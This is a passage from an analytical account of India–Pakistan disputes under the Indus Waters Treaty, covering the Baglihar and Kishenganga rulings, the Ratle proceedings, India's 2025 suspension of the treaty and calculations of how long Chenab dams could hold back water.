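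The outlets mattered more than the cut in pondage, which took about 5 million cubic metres from India's control. In *Outlets, Spillways and Power Intakes*, a set of slides for Pakistan's side in a later arbitration, Webb (2024) calculated that the outlets at 808 metres gave India control over about 209 million cubic metres, more than six times the permitted pondage. The figure comes from one party to the dispute, but it follows fairly directly from the depth of the outlets, 28 metres below the dead storage level. Lafitte approved the outlets and would have preferred them about 8 metres lower, to protect the settlement of Pul Doda from flooding.

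He also said that India should use the outlets each year during the monsoon to lower the reservoir to about 818 metres, 17 metres below the dead storage level in India's design, so that the river could carry silt out through them. The treaty defines dead storage as water not used for operational purposes. Lafitte took "operational" to mean generating power, and concluded that India could lower the water below that level for maintenance. He did not think a plant could last without such maintenance.

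Both governments claimed to have won. Pakistan's minister for water and power, Liaquat Ali Jatoi, said the decision found that India's design violated the treaty. Business Recorder's *Baglihar dam design violates treaty* (2007) reported his account under a headline that attributed the finding to the World Bank, though the Bank had only appointed Lafitte. India said that its design had been upheld and that the three changes arose from "calculations and not from basic principles". It also said it had offered to reduce the freeboard before the case began. In a cable that Dawn later published, the US embassy also treated the changes as minor.

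India had the stronger argument. Jatoi was right that Lafitte had found three features contrary to the treaty, and Business Recorder reported the reductions accurately. But it said the ruling on pondage had found India's method wrong, when Lafitte had mostly rejected Pakistan's method and changed India's result. Pakistan also lost on the flood, the gates and the outlets. India said openly that the ruling on outlets would help it deal with silt in later projects and would "deeply influence all future interpretations" of the treaty. Pakistan had reason to take this seriously because it expected India to build dozens more plants on the Chenab alone.

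India had to apply the changes to a half-built dam. While Lafitte was still at work, the government told Parliament that about half the concrete for the dam blocks was in place and that one of the first three turbines was installed. The finished dam matches his main figures, with its top at a level of 843 metres and pondage of 32.56 million cubic metres above the 836-metre level.

### Kishenganga

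The Kishenganga dispute was mainly about where the water would go. The river, called the Kishenganga in India and the Neelum in Pakistan, rises in Indian-administered Kashmir, crosses into Pakistani-administered Kashmir and joins the Jhelum at Muzaffarabad. India wanted to divert water from it near Gurez, send it through a 330-megawatt plant and release it into another tributary of the Jhelum. The water would still reach Pakistan but would bypass the Neelum valley. Pakistan feared losing flow in the valley and at its own 969-megawatt plant, which it began building on the same river in 2008.

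Pakistan learned of the scheme in 1988. India's first design had a reservoir of 220 million cubic metres. In 2006 India replaced it with a run-of-river design that held 18.35 million. This largely resolved the concern about storage but kept the diversion.

In 2009 Pakistan's commissioner thought a neutral expert could decide the remaining technical questions, about pondage, outlets and spillways, but that the two remaining legal questions had to go to a court. The first was whether India could divert the river at all. The second was whether India could lower a reservoir below its dead storage level without an unforeseen emergency. Lafitte had answered yes to the second only two years before, so the request looks partly like an attempt to get a different answer. Pakistan applied for a Court of Arbitration on 17 May 2010. The court, the first under the treaty, had seven members.

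In September 2011 the court restricted construction so that it would not decide the case before the ruling. India could continue with most of the project, but apart from the dam's foundations below the surface, it could not build permanent works on or above the riverbed that might prevent the river's full flow from being restored. Engineers from both countries were to inspect the site together. Construction at Baglihar had faced no comparable restriction.

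In its partial award of 18 February 2013, the court allowed the diversion. The treaty permits one if it is "necessary" for generating power. Pakistan had argued that this meant indispensable. The court gave the word its ordinary meaning, required for a purpose, but warned that India could not be the sole judge of what was necessary. The diversion met this standard because India could not generate significant power at Gurez without moving the water.

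The final award, of 20 December 2013, still required India to release at least 9 cubic metres of water a second below the dam, or the river's entire flow when it was less than that. Seven years after the diversion began, either country could ask for this minimum to be reconsidered. India kept its project, and Pakistan got a guaranteed flow in the valley, though not the undiverted river it had asked for.

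### Flushing

The court's answer to Pakistan's second question affected far more than one plant. Webb's slides describe three ways to manage silt. In drawdown flushing, the operator empties or nearly empties the reservoir so that the river runs fast across the bottom and scours out old silt through low outlets. In sluicing, which does not require emptying the reservoir, the operator opens large gates during a flood so that muddy water passes through before much of the silt can settle. Opening a low outlet while the water stays high clears only a small cone of silt near the opening.

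Engineers favor flushing because it clears silt from a reservoir, but it gives the upstream state the control that the treaty was meant to limit, since the operator must release a large volume of water and then refill the reservoir. The release can also send very dirty water downstream.

The court ruled that India could not lower the reservoir of a run-of-river plant on the western rivers below its dead storage level except in an unforeseen emergency, and that a build-up of silt was not one. India therefore could not use drawdown flushing at Kishenganga. In May 2013 it asked the court to confirm that whether future plants could use flushing would depend on each site and on whether other ways of controlling silt would work there. The court refused in December and said that the ban was general. It said that India was responsible for finding suitable sites and designs, and might have to treat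 a site as unavailable if it had too much silt to manage without flushing.

The court contradicted Lafitte on a point of law. He had held that India could draw on dead storage for maintenance and recommended that it do so every year, but the court held that the treaty prohibited this. In interpreting the treaty, Lafitte wanted to use the best modern engineering to fulfil all of its purposes, including the fullest use of the rivers. The court treated the limit on dead storage as part of the bargain, even where it made good engineering harder.

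The court avoided a direct conflict with Lafitte's decision by exempting plants already in operation, and those under construction whose designs Pakistan had received and not objected to. Baglihar was in operation, so the new ban on flushing did not apply to it. Oddly, this meant India could keep flushing Baglihar's large reservoir on the Chenab but could not flush a much smaller one at Kishenganga. The exemption probably did not help India at Salal, where the 1978 agreement contained its own ban.

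The two decisions also left unclear whether India could still build low outlets. Lafitte had approved them partly because India would use them to lower the reservoir and clear silt, but the court later banned lowering the reservoir for that purpose. At a commission meeting in 2015, Pakistan's commissioner complained that India kept proposing low outlets. He did not object to sluicing, but said that gates near the top of a dam could do it. India's side replied that the restriction was "operational", that India had promised to obey it, and that nothing in the treaty or the award prevented it from placing outlets low in a dam.

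India offered a promise about how it would run the plants, while Pakistan wanted dams that could not be run any other way. The treaty gives Pakistan considerable support, since it restricts the size and position of openings as well as how India uses them. But it also allows low outlets where silt makes them necessary, so it does not fully settle the matter. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an organization in The Hague that serves as secretariat in cases under the treaty but does not decide them, a 2025 ruling in a later case requires India to start from designs without low outlets and lets it add them only if no other method works.

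Indian critics object to the ban on practical grounds. NatStrat's *Revisiting the Indus Waters Treaty* says that it denies India modern techniques and shortens the life of its plants, and points out that Pakistan uses the same techniques on its own dams. The turbines at Salal show that the harm is real. The comparison with Pakistan is weaker, because the treaty restricts India as the upstream state, and Pakistan has no rival downstream whose water it could interrupt. According to Webb's slides, flushing is rarely the only way to manage silt. If that is right, India has lost a convenient method rather than an essential one. But the claim came from Pakistan's lawyers and may not hold for every site on a river as muddy as the Chenab.

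### Compliance and trust

India carried out the design changes it accepted at Salal and those that Lafitte ordered at Baglihar, and both are visible in the finished dams. The evidence for Kishenganga is thinner. India is on record promising to respect the limit on flushing, but Pakistan found it harder to check whether 9 cubic metres of water a second was flowing past the dam. Pakistan's commissioner testified in the later arbitration that Pakistan had been asking since 2014 to inspect the arrangements for releasing that water, and that no inspection tours of any kind had taken place since 2019. India did not take part in that case, so its account is missing. Even if the testimony is accurate, it shows that Pakistan could not verify India's compliance, not that India broke the award.

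Pakistan accepted Lafitte's decision as binding but not his reasoning. Seventeen years later, Webb's slides still listed "errors" in it. Webb objected that Lafitte had let economics determine the arrangement of the spillway and had drawn on projects in Uganda, the Gambia, Sudan and Portugal, where the treaty has no force. India was similarly unhappy with the flushing ruling, as its request for clarification had shown.

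Even after the unwelcome Baglihar ruling, the commission soon resolved questions about three other Indian plants, Nimoo Bazgo, Chutak and Uri-II. It had less success after 2013. Pakistan returned to the questions about Kishenganga's design that the court had not decided, and raised very similar ones about Ratle, a planned 850-megawatt plant on the Chenab. When talks failed in 2016, Pakistan asked for a Court of Arbitration and India asked for a neutral expert. Each chose the kind of body that had previously agreed with it about emptying reservoirs.

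## Kishenganga and Ratle before two forums since 2016

Pakistan applied for a Court of Arbitration on 19 August 2016, raising seven complaints about the Kishenganga and Ratle plants. It said that settling them mattered all the more because India was developing many other plants on the western rivers. The figures below come from Pakistan's request, as quoted in the Court of Arbitration's *Award on the Competence of the Court* (2023).

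| Feature Pakistan objected to | Kishenganga | Ratle |
|---|---|---|
| Pondage | 7.55 million cubic metres | 23.86 million |
| Turbine intakes | Too low | Too low |
| Low outlets for silt | Three large gated openings | Five large gated openings |
| Bottom of the spillway gates | 14.5 m below dead storage level | About 31 m below |
| Freeboard | Not in the request | 2 m |

Pakistan also asked for an interim order to stop India building or operating the disputed works. On 4 October India asked the World Bank to appoint a neutral expert on largely the same questions. India objected to the court of arbitration, but some press accounts wrongly say that it opposed the expert's appointment. The official page on the expert's case, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)*, lists India as the claimant and Pakistan as the respondent.

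### The World Bank's pause

The World Bank helps set up the bodies that decide disputes under the treaty, but does not decide them itself. Each country was supposed to name two of the court's seven arbitrators. The other three, called umpires, had to be neutral. India named nobody within its 30 days. When the two governments could not agree on the umpires, the treaty called for drawing lots to decide who would choose them, and India would not take part in that either. Pakistan asked the Bank's president to find someone else to draw the lots.

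The Bank now had two requests about the same dams. If it acted on both, an engineer and a court might reach opposite conclusions about the same spillway, but acting on only one would in effect mean choosing between the two countries' readings of the treaty. On 12 December 2016 it suspended both appointments, and the pause lasted nearly six years.

The delay suited India better than Pakistan. Without a court, nobody could rule on Pakistan's request to stop the works, and Kishenganga was running by the time the court heard arguments about run-of-river design in 2024. Pakistan also had to replace Bruno Simma, one of the arbitrators it had named in 2016, with the Jordanian judge Awn Shawkat Al-Khasawneh because Simma had taken on other commitments.

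In October 2022 the Bank ended the pause by letting both cases go ahead. It appointed Michel Lino as neutral expert on 13 October, and the court was in place the same month, chaired by Sean Murphy, an American professor. According to Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026), the Bank saw practical and legal challenges in running both at once. India still refused to name its arbitrators, so the court has five members instead of seven, two of them chosen by Pakistan.

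India has boycotted the court ever since, but at first it took part in the expert's case. Its representatives signed his terms of appointment in 2023, and India hired a prominent advocate, Harish Salve, as lead counsel. The Permanent Court of Arbitration provides the secretariat for both cases, which may be one reason press reports confuse them.

### One step after another

India's objection to the court rests on the names Article IX of the treaty gives a disagreement at each stage. A "question" that the commissioners cannot settle becomes a "difference", which either commissioner can take to a neutral expert if he thinks it is on the treaty's list of technical matters. It becomes a "dispute" for a court if it falls outside the list or if the expert says it should be treated as one. Vishnu Dutt Sharma, a former legal adviser to India's foreign ministry, calls this a "clear-cut distinction"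 in ETV Bharat's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026).

India reads these as steps the two countries must take in order, which would mean Pakistan could not skip the expert on matters an expert could decide. India also relies on a rule in the same article that the steps leading to a court do not apply to a difference while an expert is dealing with it.

India's argument has some force. Lafitte had decided such matters at Baglihar, and in 2009 Pakistan's own commissioner had thought an expert could decide the technical ones at Kishenganga. If a government could take such matters straight to a court, the treaty's list would lose much of its purpose.

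The timing supports Pakistan's position, however. No expert was dealing with the matter when Pakistan applied for a court, and India did not request an expert until more than six weeks later. If a later request for an expert could halt a case already under way, either country could use one to stall. The drafters do not seem to have expected the two governments to file rival requests within weeks of each other.

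India made its arguments in a letter to the World Bank dated 21 December 2022, not to the court. The court drew six objections from the letter, held a hearing on them in May 2023 without India, and rejected them all on 6 July. It held that it could judge its own competence, that Pakistan's complaints amounted to a dispute, and that Pakistan had followed the steps required before going to a court. It also held that it was properly constituted without India's two arbitrators and that the expert's appointment did not bar it from acting, and it rejected India's argument that a court was unnecessary. The court's rules gave India another seven days to name its arbitrators, but India named none.

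On 7 January 2025 Lino decided that he was competent too, in a ruling cited by the Court of Arbitration. This left two bodies claiming authority over largely the same complaints. If he had found that the questions lay outside the list of matters he could decide, they would have gone to the court under the treaty, ending the duplication.

### General rules first

The court avoided an immediate clash by first deciding what the treaty meant and leaving the designs of Kishenganga and Ratle for later, because Lino was already examining them. Its award of 8 August 2025 therefore set rules for all new run-of-river plants on the western rivers except small ones, without deciding whether either plant broke them. The court restated the main holdings in its *Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026).

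The court started from India's duty to "let flow" the western rivers for Pakistan's unrestricted use. It treated hydropower as an exception to that duty and read the exception strictly. India may build only what the treaty allows, even if engineers would consider another design ideal. But the court also ruled out reading the limits so strictly that India could not generate power from plants that complied with them. It justified this approach by citing Pakistan's vulnerability as the downstream state and the potential for serious conflict over the rivers.

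The court also ruled on how much weight earlier decisions carry, which mattered because Lafitte and the 2013 court had disagreed about emptying reservoirs. It held that a neutral expert's decision is binding only for the plant he was asked about. A court's award binds both countries as well as later courts and experts, and so do its general interpretations of the treaty and the reasoning needed to understand them. India can therefore keep the outlets Lafitte approved at Baglihar, but his decision does not entitle it to similar ones elsewhere.

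On this view, Lino must apply the court's interpretation when he judges Kishenganga and Ratle. It is somewhat circular for a court to rule that its decisions bind a rival body, especially when one party denies that the court is lawful. Still, placing the court above the expert fits the treaty reasonably well, since a court can hear any question about the treaty and an expert can hear only certain technical ones.

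Because India was absent, the court looked for India's views in the commission's records and in the pleadings from earlier cases. It also ordered Pakistan to produce documents from its files. In April 2024 the court's members visited Pakistan's Neelum–Jhelum plant to see how run-of-river plants work. These steps could not fully replace an opponent who can challenge the evidence, but the outcome was not one-sided.

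The court preferred India's method of limiting pondage. Pakistan had argued that the limit should depend only on the river's flow, while India had long also counted the size of the turbines and the expected demand for electricity. Al-Khasawneh dissented, calling the majority's reasoning "fundamentally misconceived" in his *Partly Dissenting Opinion*. Jeffrey Minear replied in his *Concurring Opinion* that this was the only point on which the members disagreed. Donald Blackmore, Pakistan's other appointee, therefore joined the majority in ruling against Pakistan. This is evidence of the court's independence, though it does not settle India's complaint that the court should never have been set up.

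Pakistan then asked the court to clarify several points, and the court replied on 8 November 2025. The most important clarification was that India must meet the treaty's design limits when it plans a plant, and cannot satisfy them by promising to operate the plant with restraint. India had offered such a promise about low outlets at the commission in 2015. The court declined to explain how India should estimate turbine capacity and demand when calculating pondage, because it had not yet decided the matter. It was open to another round of argument, and five days later Pakistan asked for one.

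### How assumptions change the pondage

The treaty limits pondage to twice the amount a plant needs for "firm power". This is the power available at the river's minimum mean discharge, roughly its average flow in the driest ten days of a typical year. A plant could produce firm power steadily without storing any water, so it needs pondage only to follow changes in demand. The calculation may count only water that the plant stores and releases within seven days.

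An example with invented numbers shows why the assumptions matter. Suppose the minimum flow is 100 cubic metres a second and the turbines can pass 600, so they can use a day's water in four hours. During the other 20 hours the plant stores the full flow, or 7.2 million cubic metres (100 × 20 × 3,600). Doubling that gives a limit of 14.4 million. If the turbines instead pass 200 cubic metres a second for 12 hours, the plant has to store only 4.32 million, and the limit falls to 8.64 million.

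The table gives results for four generation patterns on this imaginary river. In the last, the turbines stop at midnight each day.

| Assumed use of the turbines | Storage needed (million cubic metres) | Permitted pondage (million cubic metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 75 cubic metres a second for 16 hours, 150 for 8 hours | 1.44 | 2.88 |
| 200 for 12 hours a day | 4.32 | 8.64 |
| 600 for 4 hours a day | 7.20 | 14.40 |
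| 600 for 4.8 hours on weekdays and 2 hours on Saturdays and Sundays | 15.55 | 31.10 |

The last pattern needs the most storage because the reservoir fills over the weekend and empties during the week. The treaty's general rule on releases still allows it. All the water that arrives over seven days must leave in the same seven days, and each day's release must be between 30 and 130 per cent of that day's inflow. (Stricter limits apply on the main Chenab.) The permitted pondage on the same river can therefore vary almost elevenfold under the general rule.

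India had argued in earlier cases and at the commission that the release rules were the only limit it had to respect. It said the treaty did not restrict the capacity of its turbines or how it varied their output to meet demand. Pakistan objected that this reading let India choose whatever assumptions produced the largest reservoir.

The court settled the method in a unanimous award on 15 May 2026. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026), India's assumptions about capacity and demand must be "realistic, well-founded, and defensible", meaning they must match how India will actually run the plant. The capacity must also fit the data on the river's flow, and the expected output must fit the needs of the electricity grid. These requirements apply even if the plant obeys the release rules.

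The court will presume that a pattern of generation is acceptable if the plant supplies power at times of peak demand and spreads its output across the week in line with actual demand. India can justify a different pattern, but only with specific data. The weekend pattern in the illustration would probably not qualify, because dry-season demand on India's northern grid is, according to Pakistan, about 99 per cent of the weekly average at weekends and 101 per cent on weekdays. The four-hour pattern is harder to judge, because demand on that grid peaks twice a day, at about 11 in the morning and 8 in the evening.

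Pakistan gave the court the example of India's Kiru plant on the Chenab, for which India had claimed pondage of 20.22 million cubic metres. Pakistan recalculated the pondage assuming that the turbines would run at an efficient output, that one would be out of service for maintenance, and that India would leave some water in the river for the environment. Its results ranged from 4.20 to 7.72 million cubic metres, so India's figure was between 2.6 and 4.8 times as large. Pakistan chose the assumptions and India was not there to dispute them, so the exercise is better evidence of how sensitive the calculation is to its assumptions than of the correct figure for Kiru.

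India's logbooks may be stronger evidence. They record how India used the pondage at Baglihar and Kishenganga. India had given them to Lino, and he allowed Pakistan to pass them to the court in March 2026. Pakistan calculated that Baglihar used less than 30 per cent of its pondage 99 per cent of the time, and that at Kishenganga, designed for 7.55 million cubic metres, India needed more than 1 million only 1 per cent of the time. Outsiders cannot check these figures because the logbooks are confidential. Even if the figures are right, India could reply that it needs the rest for unusual days, but the court's test makes that defence difficult unless India can show that such days are a realistic part of the plant's operation.

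Pakistan did not get everything it asked for. It wanted India to report separate turbine capacities for firm power and for secondary power, the extra power a plant can generate when the river is higher. The court held that the treaty required one combined figure, as India had argued in the Baglihar case.

Pakistan did better on minimum flows. If India must keep water in the river to prevent significant environmental harm to Pakistan, it has to account for that water in the calculation or regulate the flow again below the plant. In the illustration, a constant release of 20 cubic metres a second would reduce the storage needed for the four-hour pattern from 7.2 to 5.76 million cubic metres, and the limit from 14.4 to 11.52 million.

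The award did not set a figure for Kishenganga or Ratle. India's foreign ministry said it "categorically rejects" the decision of an "illegally constituted so-called Court of Arbitration", as Dawn's *Pakistan hails PCA's decision in IWT proceedings* reported. This rejection included the findings in India's favour.

### The expert's timetable

By then India had also left the expert's case, which it had requested itself. It suspended the treaty in April 2025, later stopped taking part in the case, and did not attend a meeting with Lino that November. Pakistan, which had originally wanted a court, said it would continue to take part fully, according to Dawn's *Pakistan committed to IWT proceedings despite India's move* (2025). Lino said he would decide the case even if India stayed away, without a second round of written arguments or further site visits.

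Pakistan worried that the decision would come too late for Ratle. India had given Lino a construction schedule in February 2025. Pakistan's commissioner said that under this schedule, concrete would reach the crest of the low spillway by 31 January 2027 and the crest of the upper spillway by 15 February. After that, he said, undoing the work would be "difficult, expensive and potentially impossible".

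According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, Lino refused to make India promise not to build up to the level of a spillway crest until at least 30 days after a second site visit. Pakistan then asked him to rule on Ratle's outlets, spillways, intakes and freeboard by mid-June 2026 and to leave pondage for later. He refused this request too in a letter of 18 December, which the Permanent Court of Arbitration (2025) published.

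Lino argued that the parts of a dam depend on one another and that pondage was the natural place to begin. Until engineers settle its volume, they cannot fix the dead storage level or say how far below it an outlet or intake would be. He thought gaining a few months did not justify the risk of missing something. He also found the press reports of faster construction vague, since some said the project was behind schedule. His engineering reasoning was sound, but it left Pakistan facing the same problem as at Baglihar.

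An earlier timetable from the Permanent Court of Arbitration had set his final decision for 29 January 2027, two days before the low spillway was due to reach its crest. He has since cancelled some intermediate deadlines and added a modelling exercise by outside specialists. He is now due to decide by July 2027, according to Geo News' *The Hague court orders India to uphold Indus Water Treaty with Pakistan* (2026). If India keeps to its schedule, both spillways will have been at full height for about five months by then. The court ordered limits on the work at Ratle in August 2026, but India does not recognize the court.

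## India's suspension of the treaty in 2025

In 1965, weeks after a ceasefire with Pakistan, opposition members asked India's government to suspend the treaty, and it refused. On 23 April 2025 the government suspended it, although the two countries were not at war. By then Indian ministers had been threatening for nearly nine years to use the rivers against Pakistan, and the treaty's commission had not met for almost three years.

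### Threats and notices, 2016 to 2024

On 18 September 2016 gunmen attacked an Indian army base at Uri in Kashmir and killed 19 soldiers. India blamed militants from Pakistan. Eight days later India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told officials reviewing the treaty that "blood and water cannot flow together". Pakistan had asked for a Court of Arbitration on Kishenganga and Ratle a month before the attack, so the Indian government was already unhappy about the treaty. India put the commission's talks on hold, but the two commissioners met again in March 2017.

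India's next threat came in February 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, also in Kashmir. Nitin Gadkari, the minister for water resources, announced that India would stop its share of the water from flowing to Pakistan. He meant unused water in the eastern rivers, which India could keep without breaking the treaty, by finishing its dams and canals.

The commission stopped working some time before India suspended the treaty in April 2025, so the suspension probably made an existing breakdown official. According to Peoples' Review's *Escalating Indo-Pakistan water dispute* (2026), Pakistan's commissioner, Syed Muhammad Mehar Ali Shah, told a seminar in Islamabad in June 2026 that the commission had last met in May 2022 and that India's monthly river data had been outstanding since August 2023. Business Standard instead reports that India halted the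 meetings and the routine data within weeks of the suspension. Shah speaks for one side, but his date for the last meeting matches the Court of Arbitration's record.

The reason the meetings stopped is less clear. In October 2022 the World Bank let the court and the neutral expert proceed in parallel, over India's objection to the court, and in January 2023 India formally asked Pakistan to modify the treaty. That timing suggests the dispute over dams mattered more than any attack. India sent another notice in September 2024, this time also asking for a review. According to NewsBricks' *India says Indus Water Treaty remains in abeyance*, India cited climate change, environmental pressure, population growth, rising demand for water, new technology and its need for hydropower. The notices could not change the treaty by themselves, because it allows changes only through another ratified treaty,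 and Pakistan did not agree to renegotiate.

### Pahalgam and the fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and identified two of the three attackers as Pakistanis, according to *India-Pakistan Conflict*, a report in the Marathi newspaper eSakal. Pakistan denied involvement and called for a neutral investigation.

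The next day a committee of senior Indian ministers decided to hold the treaty in abeyance "until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border ...". The treaty has no such term. India has not withdrawn from it and says it will resume cooperation once Pakistan meets the condition. This is linkage in its strongest form, since it makes the whole treaty depend on conduct unrelated to water.

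The condition is also very hard to meet. Pakistan could show that it had closed a camp or arrested a commander, but no government can show that it will never support militants again, and Pakistan denies that it supports them now. India has published no test for compliance and would itself decide whether Pakistan had complied. Business Standard points to a similar threat with a narrower aim. In the 1990s Türkiye threatened to cut the flow of the Euphrates unless Syria stopped sheltering the Kurdistan Workers' Party and its leader, Abdullah Öcalan. Syria held out for years, then expelled him in 1998 after Türkiye massed troops on the border. Both governments could tell whether Öcalan had left. The troops may have influenced Syria's decision more than the threat to cut the flow did.

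Pakistan answered on 24 April that it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war. Arab News (2026) reported that Yousuf Raza Gillani, the chairman of Pakistan's Senate, repeated this warning in almost the same words on 2 November 2026. The warning is about the water itself, so India could stop the meetings and withhold the data without triggering it.

The fighting began on 7 May, when India launched Operation Sindoor, a series of strikes on what it described as terrorist sites. Pakistan struck back, and a ceasefire ended the fighting on 10 May. India kept the treaty suspended after the ceasefire, whereas the commissioners had eventually gone back to work after the wars of 1965 and 1971.

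### What India stopped

In June 2025 India's foreign ministry said that during the abeyance India was "no longer bound to perform any of its obligations" (quoted in NDTV's *Indus Treaty "Suspended" Till Pak Stops Cross-Border Terrorism*, 2026). In practice India has not dropped all its obligations at once, and some of those it dropped had already lapsed.

| Duty under the treaty | Before April 2025 | Since April 2025 |
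|---|---|---|
| Commission meetings | None after May 2022 | India has halted them |
| Routine river data | Overdue from August 2023, according to Pakistan | India has stopped the exchange |
| Inspection tours | None since 2019, according to Pakistan | India has not answered Pakistan's requests |
| Information about new works | India sent notices of its plants | India has not answered Pakistan's requests |
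| Flood warnings | The commissioners exchanged them | India sends them through its High Commission |
| Water of the western rivers | It flowed to Pakistan | It still flows, with disputed changes from day to day |

Shah said that Pakistan had kept sending its own data and asking for meetings. He had also written to his Indian counterpart four times about sudden changes in the Chenab, most recently the night before his speech, and had received no reply. He complained that without data the downstream state has to guess "whether it faces nature or the upstream operation", but he did not claim that India had caused the changes.

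### Silt and gates at Salal and Baglihar

India first used the suspension to clear silt. In May 2025 it flushed the Salal and Baglihar reservoirs on the Chenab, then closed gates to refill them. Pakistani officials reported that the river fell steeply while the reservoirs refilled. Lafitte, the neutral expert on Baglihar, had recommended flushing that reservoir during the monsoon, when the river is high and refilling takes only a small part of its flow. India instead did this in May, when farmers downstream are starting the summer crop. India had also promised in 1978 not to draw down the dead storage at Salal except in an emergency.

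Work at both dams continued, and Organiser's *J&K* (2026) reported more desilting in July 2026, this time in the wet season. In August the operators of Dulhasti, another plant on the Chenab, warned that flushing its reservoir would raise the river by 2 to 3 metres, according to Kashmir Life's *Chenab Water Level Expected to Rise*. They described the flushing as periodic and mandatory.

India has so far recovered little storage at Salal. A survey in May 2025 found just under 10 million cubic metres, out of an original 284 million. By January 2026 the figure was 14 million, according to Business Today's *Indus Waters Treaty suspension* (2026). Dredging can explain only a small part of that gain. It began on 25 November 2025 and had removed about 178,000 tonnes of silt by late February, according to NDTV's *How Indus Treaty Pause Gives New Lease Of Life* (2026). That much silt fills between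 0.1 and 0.2 million cubic metres. The rest of the gain must come from flushing, the monsoon or a difference between the two surveys.

The dredger also cannot remove sediment as fast as the river brings it down. The Tribune's *NHPC steps up Salal Dam desilting in Chenab to reclaim lost storage* puts its capacity at 2,500 cubic metres of slurry an hour, of which 10 to 15 per cent is solid. Running nonstop all year, it would remove at most 3.3 million cubic metres of sediment, while the Chenab brings down about 32 million a year by the usual estimate. A second company was due to join the work, but two dredgers would still remove only a small share of that.

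India's tender to reopen the six under-sluices it had plugged at Salal may be the more important step. Reopening them would let India flush the reservoir properly, and would restore the control over the water that worried Pakistan in the 1970s.

### Flood warnings

Flood warnings were the one exchange India continued. It sent Pakistan 23 of them through the Indian High Commission during the 2025 floods. The same arrangement applied in 2026, but India had sent none by 23 July because the rivers had not risen high enough, according to government sources quoted by ABP Live (2026). India calls the warnings humanitarian and denies that it owes them. Yet it still follows the Permanent Indus Commission's old practice in deciding when to send one, because the treaty sets no numerical threshold for an extraordinary flood. The warnings cover readings at the last Indian gauges on the Chenab, Tawi, Ravi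 and Sutlej.

The arrangement soon came under strain when the Chenab rose between 20 and 23 July 2026 and Pakistani media accused India of flooding the country on purpose. India's foreign ministry blamed heavy rain over Jammu and pointed out that Pakistan's own flood forecasters had done the same in an advisory of 22 July. India had the better evidence on the cause of the flood. The Indian Express' *India dismisses Pakistan flood claims* (2026) reported at least 37 deaths from the rains in Pakistan, but these came from flash floods and landslides across several regions, some far from the Chenab.

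A Pakistani official also complained that India had given no advance information on upstream flows. India answered that the river had never reached the level that requires a special warning. Both statements can be true, because warnings that start at extreme floods don't cover an ordinary rise or a dam that is filling or emptying. Routine data would help Pakistan track these changes, but India no longer sends it. The Tribune's *Baseless* (2026) reports that India promised to keep sharing high-flood data through diplomats "as and when a situation arises".

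### How long India could hold back the Chenab

A dam can hold back a river only until its reservoir is full. With the river at 200 cubic metres a second, Salal's 14 million cubic metres of empty space would fill in about 19 hours.

The table uses three flows. The winter figure of 200 cubic metres a second is an assumed round number for the driest weeks. The average of 930 comes from the Court of Arbitration's data for 1993 to 2022. The summer figure of 3,500 was measured on a day of low-level flooding in August 2026 at Marala, the barrage where Pakistan first controls the Chenab. Daily Pakistan's *Floodwaters wreak havoc across Punjab, GB and Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* reports it as 123,700 cusecs (cubic feet a second).

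| Space to fill | Million cubic metres | Winter (200) | Average (930) | Summer flood (3,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salal, January 2026 | 14 | 19 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Baglihar, pondage only | 32.56 | 45 hours | 10 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Salal and Baglihar's pondage | 46.56 | 2.7 days | 14 hours | 3.7 hours |
| The same, plus Kiru and Ratle as designed | 90.64 | 5.2 days | 27 hours | 7 hours |
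| Baglihar, after emptying it to its low outlets | 209 | 12 days | 2.6 days | 17 hours |
| Salal as built, with no silt | 284 | 16 days | 3.5 days | 23 hours |

These times are close to upper limits because they assume that India starts with empty reservoirs, shuts every gate and turbine, and gives up the electricity. Even then, streams that join the Chenab below the dams would still reach Pakistan.

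With the storage it can use in normal operation, India can interrupt the Chenab for two or three days in winter and a few hours in a summer flood. That storage holds less than 0.2 per cent of the river's annual flow. This is far too little to deprive Pakistan of water, but an interruption at sowing time could disrupt a week's irrigation.

India would have to empty the Baglihar reservoir first, releasing the 209 million cubic metres that Pakistan's lawyers calculated, before it could hold back the same amount. Releasing that water over a single day would add about 2,400 cubic metres a second to the river, twelve times the assumed winter flow, and refilling the reservoir could then cause a shortage of up to twelve days. India's leverage therefore lies in flushing the reservoir out of season, which could cause both a surge and a shortage downstream.

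The same arithmetic can be used to check press reports. Dunya News' *Indian water aggression as Chenab River flow drops by 53,000 cusecs* (2026) blamed the Salal and Baglihar dams for a fall of that size, about 1,500 cubic metres a second, at Marala within a day in August 2026. Holding back that much for a full day would take 130 million cubic metres of storage, nearly three times what the two dams normally have, so they could have done it for under nine hours unless India had emptied Baglihar beforehand. A simpler explanation is that a flood was receding, since about 150,000 cusecs had been coming through Salal a few days earlier, according to Pakistan Times' *India Opens All Gates of Salal Dam*. India could have settled the matter by sharing its reservoir readings, but it did not.

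Claims that India caused the floods look weaker still. Salal's entire 14 million cubic metres could supply a flood of 150,000 cusecs for only 55 minutes. When a reservoir that small opens its gates in a flood, it mostly passes on water already coming down the river. Samaa TV's *India releases water again as Pakistan issues flood alert* described Salal's eleventh release in a row as cause for alarm, but also quoted Punjab's disaster authority as saying that the Chenab was normal.

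Indian reports also exaggerate the suspension's effect. In June 2026 the news agency ANI, in a story published by Asianet Newsable as *Indus Waters Treaty to stay in abeyance till Pak ends terror* (2026), said that Baglihar's gates had stayed closed for more than a year and offered this as proof that the suspension was working. Closed gates cannot have held back the river for that long, because the pondage would fill in two days even in winter and the water would then have to leave through the turbines or over the spillway.

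### New dams and a tunnel

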